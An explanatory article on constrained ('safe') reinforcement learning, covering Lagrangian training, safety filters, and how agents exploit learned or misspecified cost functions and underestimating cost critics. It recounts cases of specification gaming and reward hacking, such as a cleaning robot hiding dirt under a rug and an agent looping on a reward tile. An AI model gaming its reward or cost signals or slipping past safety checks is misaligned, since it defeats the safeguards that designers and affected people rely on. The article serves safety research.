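# How constrained agents exploit learned or misspecified cost functions

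## Constrained reinforcement learning and its cost signals

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high numerical score, called the reward. Constrained reinforcement learning, which many papers call "safe reinforcement learning", adds a second number, the cost, which represents harm or risk, and limits how much of it the agent may accumulate. Researchers have applied it to robots, self-driving cars and power grids, where an agent that only maximized reward could break equipment or hurt people. However, the limit applies only to the measured cost. If that cost poorly reflects the harm the designers meant to prevent, an agent can stay under the limit and still cause that harm. How this happens depends on where the cost number comes from and how the training algorithm uses it.

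### A delivery robot with a collision limit

Robot navigation is a common example in constrained reinforcement learning. At every moment, a robot carrying parcels across a loading yard is in some state (its position and speed, and the pallets and people around it) and takes an action, such as a change of speed or heading. The policy, π, gives each action a probability in each state. Training adjusts the policy, usually by changing the weights of a neural network. After each action the robot receives a reward, here points for parcels delivered, and a cost, which is 1 if it has just bumped into something and 0 if it has not. In the navigation task in *ActSafe* (2024), a paper on safe exploration, the reward is the negative distance to the target and each collision incurs a cost of 1. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, made the same 0-or-1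 cost the default in Safety Gym, their suite of simulated robot tasks.

A run lasts many steps, so the algorithm has to add the numbers up. It usually gives later steps less weight, through a discount factor γ slightly below 1: whatever happens t steps ahead counts γ^t times its face value. With γ = 0.99, a bump right now counts in full and a bump 100 steps ahead counts about 0.37. The expected discounted sum of costs is then

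J_C(π) = E[ c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ]

where E is the average over all the runs that the policy could produce. J_R(π) is the same sum with rewards in place of costs. The designers choose a budget d, the largest total cost they will allow, and the task for the algorithm becomes

maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

A Markov decision process is the usual mathematical description of states, actions and rewards, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. Adding costs and a budget makes it a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. Designers can give each kind of harm its own cost function and budget.

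The budget applies to an average. If d is 1 bump per shift, a robot that hits ten things on one shift and nothing on the next nine is exactly at its limit (leaving discounting aside). *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, concludes that constraints on expected cost cannot guarantee that any individual action is safe. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) surveys a stricter variant that limits the cost at every step.

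### The Lagrangian method

A widely used way of solving a CMDP turns the limit into a price. The algorithm works with a single quantity, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

Here λ is the Lagrange multiplier, which is non-negative. Training adjusts the policy to increase L and adjusts λ to decrease it. If the policy is over budget, the bracket is positive and increasing λ can lower L without limit, so an over-budget policy cannot remain the best choice for long. If the policy is under budget, L is smallest when λ = 0, which leaves only the reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) describes λ as a learned price of constraint violation.

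For example, suppose the robot can take two routes across the yard. The short cut through the crowded loading area earns 10 points per shift at an expected cost of 2, and the longer route by the fence earns 6 points at no cost. The budget d is 1, and λ is currently 1. If the robot takes the short cut on 80% of shifts, then J_R = 9.2 and J_C = 1.6, so L = 9.2 − 1 × (1.6 − 1) = 8.6.

The policy update comes first and holds λ fixed. Since λd is then a constant, increasing L is ordinary reinforcement learning on the combined signal "reward minus λ times cost", as *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) explains. On that signal the short cut is still worth more than the fence route (10 − 2 = 8 compared with 6), so the update makes the short cut more frequent, say 90% of shifts. Now J_R = 9.6, J_C = 1.8 and L = 8.8.

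Then the multiplier moves. The standard rule, in the form that Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give it, is

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

where η is a step size. With η = 0.5, λ goes from 1 to 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.4. The price of a bump has risen by 40%, and the short cut is now worth only 7.2.

After two more such rounds, λ passes 2, the short cut becomes worth less than the fence route, and the policy begins to move towards the fence route. But λ keeps rising while the robot uses the short cut on more than half its shifts, because J_C is still above 1. By the time the cost is back within budget, λ is well above 2, so the robot keeps moving towards the fence route until λ has come down again, giving up reward even though it is under budget. Spoor and colleagues say such oscillations arise because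 the rule accumulates past violations, and they note that the policy often breaks the limit along the way. In theory, policy updates should be fast and multiplier updates slow. One common remedy, borrowed from industrial control, makes λ also respond to the current size of the violation and to how quickly the cost is rising.

*SafeDiSTL* (2026), a paper on training several agents together, presents the two updates as an idealized template because practical algorithms use sampled estimates of reward and cost, and may change the objective or the schedule.

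### Why designers keep cost apart from reward

Subtracting a fixed penalty for each bump and training on the result would be simpler, but the right penalty is hard to choose. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of that suite, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fare is high enough relative to the fine, the car earns more by driving recklessly. With a constraint, the designers set an acceptable collision rate and the algorithm raises the fine until the car meets it. More generally, Ray and colleagues say that no formula gives the right penalty for a desired level of safety, so nobody can check the penalty before training. A penalty that is too small produces an unsafe agent, and one that is too large may produce an agent that learns nothing useful.

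In the loading yard, tuning the penalty cannot single out the best policy within the budget, which takes the short cut on half the shifts and earns 8 points at a cost of exactly 1. At a penalty of 1.9 per bump, the short cut is worth 6.2 points, compared with 6 for avoiding it, so the best policy takes it on every shift and incurs twice the budgeted cost. At 2.1, the short cut is worth 5.8 points, so the best policy never takes it. At exactly 2, all mixtures of the two choices tie.

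This is a known property of CMDPs. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) demonstrates it with a two-state problem in which the best policy has to randomize. It explains that fixing the multiplier at its ideal value leaves infinitely many policies tied, and any given one may not solve the original problem. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) places constrained problems in a wider class that no fixed reward function over states and actions can express. The ideal multiplier does still give the right value. At λ = 2, the Lagrangian equals 8 for every mixture of the two routes, and the best permitted policy also earns 8. Mathematicians call this agreement a zero duality gap. The claim that the alternating updates converge to the best permitted policy with unlimited data is based on it.

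Ray and colleagues also have practical reasons. Safety requirements tend to have a saturation point beyond which reducing cost further brings no useful gain, and a budget expresses that directly. They also conjecture that "don'ts" carry over between jobs better than "dos". For example, a reward for assembling one product helps little with another, while a cost for striking a human applies to both.

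They are right that a fixed penalty does nothing to keep the agent safe during training, when it is still making mistakes. But this argument is weaker than it looks, because the Lagrangian method doesn't guarantee safety during training either. The policy can break the limit while λ is still adapting, as the first rounds in the loading yard show. Bista warns readers not to confuse the method with a hard safeguard.

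### From the intended constraint to its enforcement

Separating cost from reward leaves open who decides what counts as a cost. Ray and colleagues acknowledge the objection that someone must still specify the cost function and that errors in it can make the agent unsafe, so constraints may only relocate the alignment problem (getting an agent to behave as its users intend). They answer that the techniques for learning reward functions from human data can also learn cost functions. This shows that constraints are compatible with learned objectives, but it does not ensure that what the system learns will be correct.

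The intended constraint is the limit on harm that the designers want respected, whether or not anything measures it. For a warehouse robot, it might be that nobody gets hurt and no goods get damaged. To train the robot on this constraint, the designers have to write a cost function, a rule that assigns a number for harm to each state and action, such as "1 for every bump that the front sensor registers". A cost function can leave out some of the harm, as this one leaves out a parcel dropped on someone's foot or a pallet clipped from behind.

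Some harms can't be defined by a short rule. Few engineers could write down when a robot is driving too close to people for comfort, though most could recognize it on video. In such cases, they train a cost model, which is a cost function learned from labels, comparisons or demonstrations. Bista notes that in language model training, the constraints become matters such as harmlessness and refusal. A cost model can assign a low cost to a harmful case that is unlike anything in its training data.

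Both kinds of cost function score one moment at a time, but the budget covers the whole run. The algorithm therefore uses a cost critic, a second learned function (usually a neural network) that estimates the total future cost of taking an action now and following the current policy afterwards. Subtracting the average for the same state from this estimate gives A_C, which measures how much costlier than usual the action is. A matching reward critic gives A_R, the equivalent for reward. The policy update makes an action more likely if A_R − λA_C is positive. With A_R = 3, A_C = 0.8 and λ = 2, the result is 1.4, so the robot will take this costlier-than-usual action more often. At λ = 4 it is −0.2, so the robot will take it less often. The cost critic can underestimate the total cost, which *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding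 and colleagues, 2025) identifies as a key cause of violations during training.

The multiplier λ rises when the estimated cost is above the budget and falls when it is below. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this makes errors in cost estimates matter differently from errors in reward estimates. Reward estimates can be far off and still useful if they rank the actions correctly, but the multiplier update compares the cost estimate with a fixed threshold, so its exact value matters. A small error can therefore move the multiplier in the wrong direction. For example, if the robot's budget is 1, its true cost is 1.1 and the estimate is 0.9, λ falls when it should rise.

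The alternative is a safety filter, often called a shield. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, define it as an automatic process that monitors a running system and changes its intended action when necessary to prevent a catastrophic failure. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026), a tutorial, divides it into a monitor that checks whether a proposed action preserves safety, a fallback policy that can keep the system safe, and a scheme for overriding the proposed action. The monitor has to look ahead, because a robot that is touching nothing may already be moving too fast to stop before it hits the next pallet. Hsu and colleagues count such a state as unsafe because no action can prevent the collision.

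Many filters do this with a barrier function, a function h of the state whose sign shows whether the system is inside a region where a suitable controller can keep it. For a slow robot that can stop at once, h could be the clearance to the nearest obstacle. The filter lets h shrink by at most a fixed fraction per step. If that fraction is a fifth, a robot with 50 cm of clearance may come at most 10 cm closer in one step. If the policy proposes moving 30 cm closer, the filter substitutes the nearest action that meets the condition. Other filters use a learned cost critic as the monitor and reject any action whose estimated future cost is above a threshold. Zhao and colleagues observe that an imperfect critic weakens the guarantee in this case.

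A filter checks each action, which a budget on expected cost cannot do. But it needs up-to-date estimates of the state, corrections the machine can physically carry out, and a fallback for when its own calculation fails. Even then, according to Hsu and colleagues, its guarantee depends on the system staying within its operational design domain, the set of conditions engineers designed it for. If rain on the yard doubles the robot's stopping distance and the filter still uses the dry-ground distance, it can allow an action that leads to a collision.

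## What it means to exploit a cost function

An agent exploits a cost function when its search for reward leads it towards the cases that the function measures incorrectly. An error that seemed negligible before training can therefore determine how the agent behaves afterwards. Exploitation is narrower than measurement error in general. For example, a safety filter with the wrong stopping distance lets some collisions through whatever the robot is doing, but that error alone is not exploitation.

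To define this exactly, suppose there were an ideal cost function that captured the whole intended constraint, and let J*(π) be a policy's expected total cost under it. Let Ĵ(π) be the total that the training algorithm works with, whether it comes from a hand-written rule, a cost model or a cost critic. With a budget d, there are two sets of policies:

truly safe: S = { π : J*(π) ≤ d }

proxy-feasible: F = { π : Ĵ(π) ≤ d }

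Training searches F for the policy with the highest reward. Cost exploitation occurs when this search favours policies that are in F but not in S. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) makes the same division among the outputs that a learned safety score accepts, and calls choosing an unsafe one "safety hacking".

### Three policies and a budget of 10

Suppose that training can produce only three policies for the delivery robot and that the budget is 10.

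| Policy | Reward | True cost | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 8 | 8 |
| B | 80 | 30 | 9 |
| C | 90 | 35 | 34 |

The optimizer rejects C, whose measured cost is far over the budget, and picks B over A because 80 is more than 50. But B's true cost is three times the budget. The measured cost is exact for A and only 1 too low for C, so an engineer who checked only those two would think the cost function was nearly perfect.

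CMDP algorithms can also mix policies, as the robot in the loading yard did with its two routes. Under the measured costs, the best mixture runs B 96% of the time and C 4%. Its measured cost is exactly 10, but its true cost is 30.2. The ideal multiplier λ, which sets the penalty per unit of cost, is 0.4 for this problem. With correct costs, λ would be about 1.5, and the best mixture would consist mostly of A and earn about 53. The error in one policy's measured cost therefore reduces the penalty by almost three-quarters.

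### Reward hacking and exploitable world models

Cost exploitation resembles the better-known problem of agents exploiting a wrong reward. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face, and it learned to flip the block over instead. In the example above, the reward is right, since B really does earn 80, and the error is in the cost.

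Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy reward function is hackable if it ranks one policy above another that the true reward function ranks higher. Suppose a cleaning robot's owner values three rooms equally. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because it never ranks one set of rooms above another that the owner values more. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms together.

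Unhackable proxies are very rare. If the set of policies includes every small adjustment to the action probabilities of some policy, then two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them is constant. This is because expected reward is a linear function of how often a policy takes each action in each state, and two linear functions that slope in different directions always rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Considering only nearly optimal policies doesn't help, but Skalse and colleagues show that useful unhackable proxies do exist for finite sets of policies.

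Their definition can be applied to costs, with lower being better, but it doesn't determine whether a budget is safe. In the three-policy example, the measured and true costs rank A, B and C in the same order, so they are unhackable on these three policies. The optimizer still picks an unsafe policy, because two costs can rank policies identically and disagree about which ones are within budget. Hackable costs can also be safe. Suppose the measured cost is the true cost plus a charge for driving over painted lines, which is harmless. The two costs will rank some policies differently, which makes them hackable. However, the measured cost is never below the true one, so every policy within the budget is safe. The theorem that unhackable rewards are very rare therefore does not rule out safe cost functions.

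*Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that the condition of Skalse and colleagues is too restrictive, and that a definition of hacking needs a threshold on true reward below which hacking has occurred. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses the true reward of a reference policy as that threshold. A definition based on a threshold is closer to cost exploitation, where the budget already provides a threshold.

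A counterpart for world models appeared in 2026. A world model is a learned model that predicts what will follow from an agent's actions, and an agent can plan or train inside it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) keeps the reward fixed and compares two models of the environment, T and T′. They are exploitable if there are policies π and π′ such that

J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π).

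Expected reward is not linear in the transition probabilities, so the proof by Skalse and colleagues doesn't apply here. The new proof uses small changes to a policy. If some change raises the expected reward under one model and lowers it under the other, the policies before and after it form an exploiting pair. On the same large policy sets as before, such a change exists unless the models rank all policies identically or one of them ranks all policies equally. Restricting the agent to a finite set of policies no longer guarantees that exploitation can be avoided.

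The paper also works out how far ahead an agent can plan before the disagreements become large. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, let δ be the model's largest error in the probability of any next event, and let ε be the size of disagreement that the designers will tolerate. The effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) must then be no longer than

H = ½ [ (1 + ε) + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ].

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, H is 11 steps. Making the model a hundred times more accurate increases H to only 101 steps. A cost function could replace the reward in this definition, since both are sums over steps. A model could then predict a lower cost for a careless route than for a careful one when the careless route's true cost is higher.

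### Random errors, permitted violations and attacks

Every cost estimate contains some error, and an agent can encounter an error by chance. Suppose 100 unsafe routes across the yard all have a higher reward than any safe route, and a noisy check has a 2% chance of wrongly accepting each one. If the robot proposes one of these routes at random, the check accepts it 2% of the time. If an optimizer tries all 100 and picks the accepted route with the highest reward, it ends up with an unsafe route 87% of the time, assuming independent errors. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of world-model safety, also distinguishes this selection effect from encountering an unfamiliar state.

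Unbiased noise is enough to start exploitation. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (2026) examines robot controllers that generate N candidate actions and choose one using a verifier's predictions of task progress and safety. When the verifier's output was noisy, a rule that never chose an action predicted to be unsafe still chose unsafe actions more often as N grew, all of which the verifier had wrongly predicted to be safe.

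The same paper excludes what it calls an "accepted unsafe choice", where the verifier predicts the violation but the action's task score outweighs the penalty. Even a perfect verifier would allow this. A budget on average cost also openly permits some harm, because low-cost runs can offset a very high-cost one. If the designers meant to limit the average, the measurement is not wrong. If they meant that no run should cost more than 20, they wrote down the wrong kind of limit, which Wang and colleagues treat as an error in the criterion. A policy that earns extra reward through that error exploits the constraint.

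An attack requires a person with a harmful aim and some form of access. In one attack that Wang and colleagues describe, the attacker inserted a rider into training videos but not into the footage that followed. A world model trained on these pairs learned to leave visible riders out of its forecasts. Cost exploitation can occur without any tampering. If a robot's bumper has no sensor on its left side, ordinary training can produce a robot that hits things with that side. The survey warns that robustness to random corruption is not evidence of robustness to an attacker who adapts to the defence. An optimizer does not aim to cause harm, but training does adapt the policy to the measurement, so tests with random errors are also weak evidence of robustness to cost exploitation.

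### Missing hazards and underestimated hazards

Policy B's measured cost is 21 too low, which could have happened in two different ways. Wang and colleagues call it a specification error when the reward, cost or constraint used to evaluate plans omits a hazard. In cost underestimation, the specification includes the hazard, but a wrong prediction of the future state or its cost makes the hazard look smaller than it is. They attribute a failure to the earliest stage that went wrong, so that nobody blames an inaccurate model for a missing objective or credits a complete objective for inaccurate predictions.

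Engineers could often tell these two cases apart by running B in a realistic simulator and adding up the costs with their own cost function. If the total is 30, the function counts the harm and the estimate was wrong, so more data or a more cautious cost critic may help. If the total is 9 and the robot is still dropping parcels on people's feet, the function doesn't count that harm. Better estimates of the existing cost would still come to 9, so the engineers need to change the specification.

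With cost models, it is harder to separate an omission from a bad prediction. If the labelled examples never showed a parcel landing on someone's foot, the model's low score for that event is partly both. Under the survey's rule, the fault would lie in the training data. Wang and colleagues conclude more generally from experiments on safe learning with world models that staying within an internal cost limit does not prove that the model predicted the real cost correctly or that the specification covered every relevant harm.

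### The argument that constrained training ends unsafe

The case for expecting exploitation rests on three premises:

1. Some proxy-feasible policies are unsafe.
2. Some of these earn more reward than every truly safe policy.
3. The optimizer is strong enough to find one of them.

If the best truly safe policy earns a reward of 50, any policy that earns more is unsafe. An optimizer that finds such a policy will choose it if the cost function accepts it, so training ends with an unsafe policy. The argument is valid, but how often it applies depends on how often its premises hold.

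**Unsafe policies that pass.** Exploitation requires that some unsafe policy be proxy-feasible, which designers can try to prevent by overestimating costs. Training returns a policy from the proxy-feasible set F, so if F lies inside the truly safe set S, exploitation is impossible, however strong the optimizer or large the reward. This condition is weaker than perfect accuracy. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) calls for a learned constraint that is functionally equivalent to the true one, but safety requires only that the learned constraint accept no unsafe policy. It may reject safe policies, though this reduces reward, and a cost function that rejects every policy is safe but leaves none to use.

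It is hard to know whether the condition holds. A neural network can represent far more policies than anyone can check, and cost estimates are often too low. Gao and colleagues link this underestimation to violations during training, and it makes F larger than it should be.

**Unsafe policies with higher reward.** A gap in the cost function may never matter if unsafe behavior doesn't increase reward. For example, if every collision delays a delivery robot by ten minutes, a careful robot may deliver more parcels than a reckless one. Whether unsafe behavior increases reward depends on the constraint. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time and staying off lava 99% of the time. Looking at the marker barely interfered with the task, and every penalty they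 tried for looking away was enough to enforce it. Avoiding lava interfered a great deal. Designers mostly add constraints because they expect this kind of conflict with the task, so unsafe behavior will often increase reward where a constraint matters most. It is harder to establish that the particular violations the cost function misses also increase reward.

Exploitation requires an optimizer strong enough to find the flaws in a cost function. Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", since training may never reach the policies that exploit the proxy. In one earlier study they cite, optimizing a flawed proxy led to reward hacking in 5 of 9 settings. Exploitation is therefore not inevitable, but it becomes more likely as algorithms improve. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one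 would miss. The change can also be abrupt. Skalse and colleagues describe experiments in which the proxy and the true reward rose together for a while before the true reward collapsed.

Some loopholes don't require a strong optimizer. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) trained a simulated robot to clean four patches of dirt on a 5 × 5 grid. The reward came from a sensor that counted the cells not reading as dirty. Covering dirt with a rug took one action, while removing it properly meant picking it up, finding the bin and depositing it there. The trained robot scored 23 out of a possible 24 on the sensor but delivered no dirt to the bin. A weaker optimizer would have been no safer, because random exploration finds the rug easily.

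Designers can also restrain the optimizer on purpose. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* describes a method that encourages the policy to stay close to a reference policy when the proxy is only weakly correlated with the true reward. This makes the policy less likely to reach a loophole far from the reference policy, but it also rules out improvements that are equally far away.

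### How constraints reduce reward hacking

Constraints can still be a good idea. Skalse and colleagues list constrained reinforcement learning among the alternatives to pure reward optimization. Roy and colleagues favor it for practical reasons, arguing that hand-built rewards take many attempts to get right and are prone to reward hacking. To show how hard it is to balance penalties in a reward, they tried seven penalty weights for each requirement in their navigation task. With the marker and lava requirements together, only 2 of 49 trained agents met both and also navigated well. When they added a third requirement, not running out of energy, none of the 343 agents met all three and navigated well.

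Roy and colleagues instead give each requirement a cost of 0 or 1 and a limit that designers can read as a frequency, such as touching lava on at most 1% of steps. The Lagrange multipliers then determine how much weight each requirement gets. With five constraints, the standard Lagrangian method kept the agent within the limits, but the agent failed at the task. After Roy and colleagues added a constraint that the agent reach its goal in 99% of episodes, the agent met all the limits and also reached the goal.

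These results show that constraints solve the weighting problem. They don't test a flawed cost, because the agents were evaluated with the same 0-or-1 signals used to train them. If the lava signal missed one patch, the algorithm would hold the agent to 1% on the rest of the lava, but the agent could cross the missed patch freely. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that arbitrary cost functions can again produce unforeseen behaviour.

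*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) gives more direct evidence that a constraint can stop an agent from cheating. In its LapGridWorld environment, an agent should travel clockwise round a track and receives 3 points whenever it moves onto a tile marked with a dollar. Without a constraint, the agent steps back and forth on one dollar tile and earns more than an expert who goes round properly. The paper's method learns the missing constraint from the expert's behaviour. It trains the agent under the current constraint, compares the agent's runs with the expert's, adjusts the constraint to separate them, and repeats. The resulting agent matched the expert's performance. A plain classifier trained to distinguish expert runs from unconstrained ones did much worse.

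Here the constraint corrected for a flawed reward by using information from the expert that the reward lacked. The world was also very small. The agent could only move clockwise or anticlockwise, so banning anticlockwise moves was enough to prevent the cheat. If the learned constraint had left one dollar tile where the agent could still step back and forth, the agent would have gone there and earned as much reward from the cheat as before.

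Osei's gridworld shows what it takes to rule this out. After seeing the robot hide dirt, Osei added a cost of 1 for each covered patch and another for ending an episode while still holding dirt. The retrained robot covered nothing and delivered two of the four patches. Osei writes that it also stopped abandoning dirt, but the reported total cost was 1. Since the robot covered no patches, that cost can only have come from a piece it was still carrying at the end.

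In this world, the rise in the sensor score always equals the number of deliveries plus the total cost, so a hard cap of K on the cost provably keeps deliveries within K of the rise. The equality holds because every patch that stops reading as dirty has been delivered, covered, or picked up and never delivered, and the cost function penalises the last two. If the robot had another way of hiding dirt that the cost function left out, it could raise the sensor score without adding to the cost, and the same training would favour that method.

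## Underestimated costs in learned cost critics

An agent can exploit a learned cost critic even when the cost function counts every harm correctly. The training algorithm relies on the critic to predict a policy's total cost, and the policy's own choices tend to make that prediction too low. Training can then produce a policy whose predicted cost is within budget but whose true cost is well over it.

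### Choosing the lowest of several noisy estimates

Suppose the delivery robot has four possible actions in some state, each with a true future cost of 5. The critic's estimate for each action is 5 plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation σ = 1. Each estimate is right on average, but an update that reduces cost favours the action with the lowest estimate. The lowest of the four estimates averages 3.97, which is 1.03σ below the true cost. With ten equally costly actions, the lowest averages 3.46, which is 1.54σ below. For a given number of actions, this gap is proportional to σ.

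The errors average zero over all the actions, but not over the actions that the policy picks. If Q(a) is the true cost of action a and ε(a) is the error in its estimate, then

E[ minₐ (Q(a) + ε(a)) ] ≤ minₐ Q(a).

To see why, let a* be the action with the lowest true cost. The lowest estimate can't be higher than the estimate for a*, which averages Q(a*), so the lowest estimate averages at most Q(a*). This argument doesn't require equal costs, normal errors or independence, but the size of the bias depends on all three. If one action has a much lower true cost than the rest, it almost always has the lowest estimate, and the bias nearly vanishes. In 1993, Thrun and Schwartz described the corresponding bias for rewards, in which an agent that picks the highest of several noisy estimates overestimates its reward.

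Most current algorithms don't compute this minimum explicitly. They shift the policy towards actions with a high A_R − λA_C, so the preference for actions with low cost estimates grows with λ and disappears when λ is 0. Gao and colleagues extend the argument to these gradual updates, showing that after a small enough step the critic underestimates the new policy's cost, provided that it did not, on average, overestimate the cost of the policy that the true costs would have produced. A critic that initially overestimates costs by enough can therefore avoid the bias, and several of the remedies use this.

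### How the error spreads through a run

A cost critic usually learns by bootstrapping, which means that its training target includes its own estimate for the next state. If the robot incurs cost c and moves to state s′, where the policy would take action a′, the target is

c + γQ̂(s′, a′).

If the policy picked a′ partly because the critic underestimated its cost, the target is also too low. The critic learns this low value for the earlier state, and that estimate is then used in the target for the state before it.

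The accumulated underestimate can be large. Suppose every state offers four equally costly actions, with fresh errors of standard deviation σ, and let B be the average underestimate. Each target includes the next state's underestimate, B, plus 1.03σ from choosing the action with the lowest estimated cost, both discounted by γ. Hence B = γ(B + 1.03σ), which gives B = 1.03σγ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, B is about 102σ, so a σ of 0.1 would produce an underestimate of about 10. The underestimate should be smaller in real critics, because actions usually differ in cost and training averages out some of the noise.

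An algorithm can avoid bootstrapping by adding up the results observed until the end of each run (a Monte Carlo estimate). *SB-TRPO* (2025) compares this with a common method that blends observed results with a critic's predictions. On a task where a simulated car drives to a goal, Monte Carlo estimates gave a 0.66 probability of a safe episode and a reward of 1.4, compared with 0.40 and 5.9 for the blend. Keeping the blend but slightly raising the algorithm's safety weight gave a probability of 0.62 and a reward of 2.3, so much of the safety gain did not require giving up bootstrapping.

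### Why cost errors do more damage than reward errors

Reward estimates only need to rank the actions correctly, but the multiplier update depends on the exact value of the cost estimate. If the cost critic is too low by b everywhere, the multiplier stops rising once the estimate equals the budget d, when the true cost is d + b. With a budget of 25 and an underestimate of 10, training settles at a true cost of 35. The policy update does not correct this, because the cost advantage A_C subtracts the average for the state, which cancels the uniform error.

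An algorithm's vulnerability to underestimated costs depends on how it gets the cost figure used to update its multiplier. Wu and colleagues' Conservative Augmented Lagrangian (CAL) gets this figure from critics evaluated on stored data. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) instead count the failures in the latest batch of runs and use the critic only to predict how the next update will change that number. A uniform underestimate cannot go unnoticed for long because the failures are counted, but errors that differ between actions can still push the policy in the wrong direction.

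CAL is an off-policy method, so it reuses data from earlier policies, whereas on-policy methods learn only from runs of the current policy. Reusing data greatly reduces trial and error, which makes training safer. But the stored data match the current policy less well, so the cost estimates contain larger errors that the policy can exploit.

### Measurements of the bias

Researchers can measure the bias by running the current policy many times and comparing its average discounted cost with the critic's estimate. Wu and colleagues did this with 100 episodes per check for the Lagrangian version of soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm. On two simulated control tasks, the critic severely underestimated the cost, and the policy did poorly at staying within the cost limit.

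Gao and colleagues used 1,000 episodes per check and found the same bias in two on-policy methods, PID-Lagrangian and constrained policy optimization (CPO). PID-Lagrangian uses the multiplier rule borrowed from industrial control, and CPO searches near the current policy for the best one within the budget. Both methods' critics consistently underestimated costs during training in several environments. In the paper's training runs, which had a budget of 25, CPO exceeded the budget when a simulated car had to reach goals while avoiding hazards, and PID-Lagrangian exceeded it on two tasks in which robots had to run under a speed limit. Both papers plot the bias without quantifying it, so they provide better evidence of its direction than of how much it contributed to the violations.

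Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, tried to separate the effect of this bias from that of reckless exploration. They trained simulated robots to reach goals or press buttons among hazards. The robots seldom hit the hazards, so most steps had a cost of zero. Early in training, the critics underestimated the cost, and the robots exceeded the cost budget in both training and testing. Changing how the robots explored made little difference. Li and colleagues conclude that underestimation is the main bottleneck when costs are sparse.

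None of these measurements proves that the policy's choices caused the bias. A neural network usually starts with outputs near zero, so a critic that has seen few collisions will underestimate their cost even if the policy picks actions at random. This could explain much of the early underestimation on tasks with sparse costs. A direct test would compare the critic's error on the actions the policy picks with its error on random actions in the same states. If the critic underestimated costs only for the picked actions, selection would be the cause.

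### Training a critic to overestimate

The method of Bharadhwaj and colleagues is an early remedy. The cost is 1 for a catastrophic failure, such as a walking robot falling over, and 0 otherwise. A failure ends the episode, so the critic estimates the probability of failing. To its usual training loss they add

α × (average estimate for stored actions − average estimate for the current policy's actions).

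Minimizing this lowers the first average and raises the second. The estimate rises most for actions that the policy favours but the data rarely contain, where an underestimate would otherwise go uncorrected.

The robot also uses the critic to screen actions. It draws up to 100 candidates from its policy and takes the one with the lowest estimated risk, even if none is below the threshold. This again favors actions whose risk the critic underestimates. If the errors were independent, the lowest of 100 estimates would be on average 2.5σ below the true value, so the deliberate overestimate would have to be at least that large to compensate. In practice, similar actions have similar errors, which reduces the effect.

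On simulated navigation, pushing and walking tasks, the method cut the rate of catastrophic failures by up to 50% compared with earlier methods, while achieving similar or better reward. Stricter thresholds slowed learning. Even with the permitted failure probability set to 0, the robots failed quite often early in training. Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute this to the critic's early inaccuracy, and note that an agent whose only safety signal is failure has to fail a few times to learn anything.

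### Ensembles of cost critics

CAL replaces the single critic with an ensemble, a group of critics with the same architecture and training data but different initial weights. It uses their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty:

Q̂_upper = mean of the estimates + k × their standard deviation.

For example, suppose four critics estimate a cost of 7, 8, 9 and 12, and the budget is 10. The mean is 9 and the standard deviation is 1.87. With k = 0.5 the upper estimate is 9.9, just within budget, and with k = 2 it is 12.7.

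Wu and colleagues set k to 0.5 on most tasks. With k = 0, agents committed significantly more violations, and on two of the navigation tasks training never produced a policy that met the constraint. A very large k reduced reward, because fewer policies passed.

The second part of CAL, the augmented Lagrangian, is meant to recover some of that reward. It replaces λ in the policy update with

λ̃ = max(0, λ + κ(Q̂_upper − d)),

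where κ is a positive constant. With λ = 1 and κ = 10, a policy that is 0.2 over budget faces a penalty weight of 3 at once, without waiting for λ to rise. A policy that is 0.1 under budget faces a weight of 0. This keeps the policy close to the limit, so the robot collects most of its data there. The critics then come to agree about that region, and the upper estimate falls towards the true cost. Without this part, performance oscillated severely.

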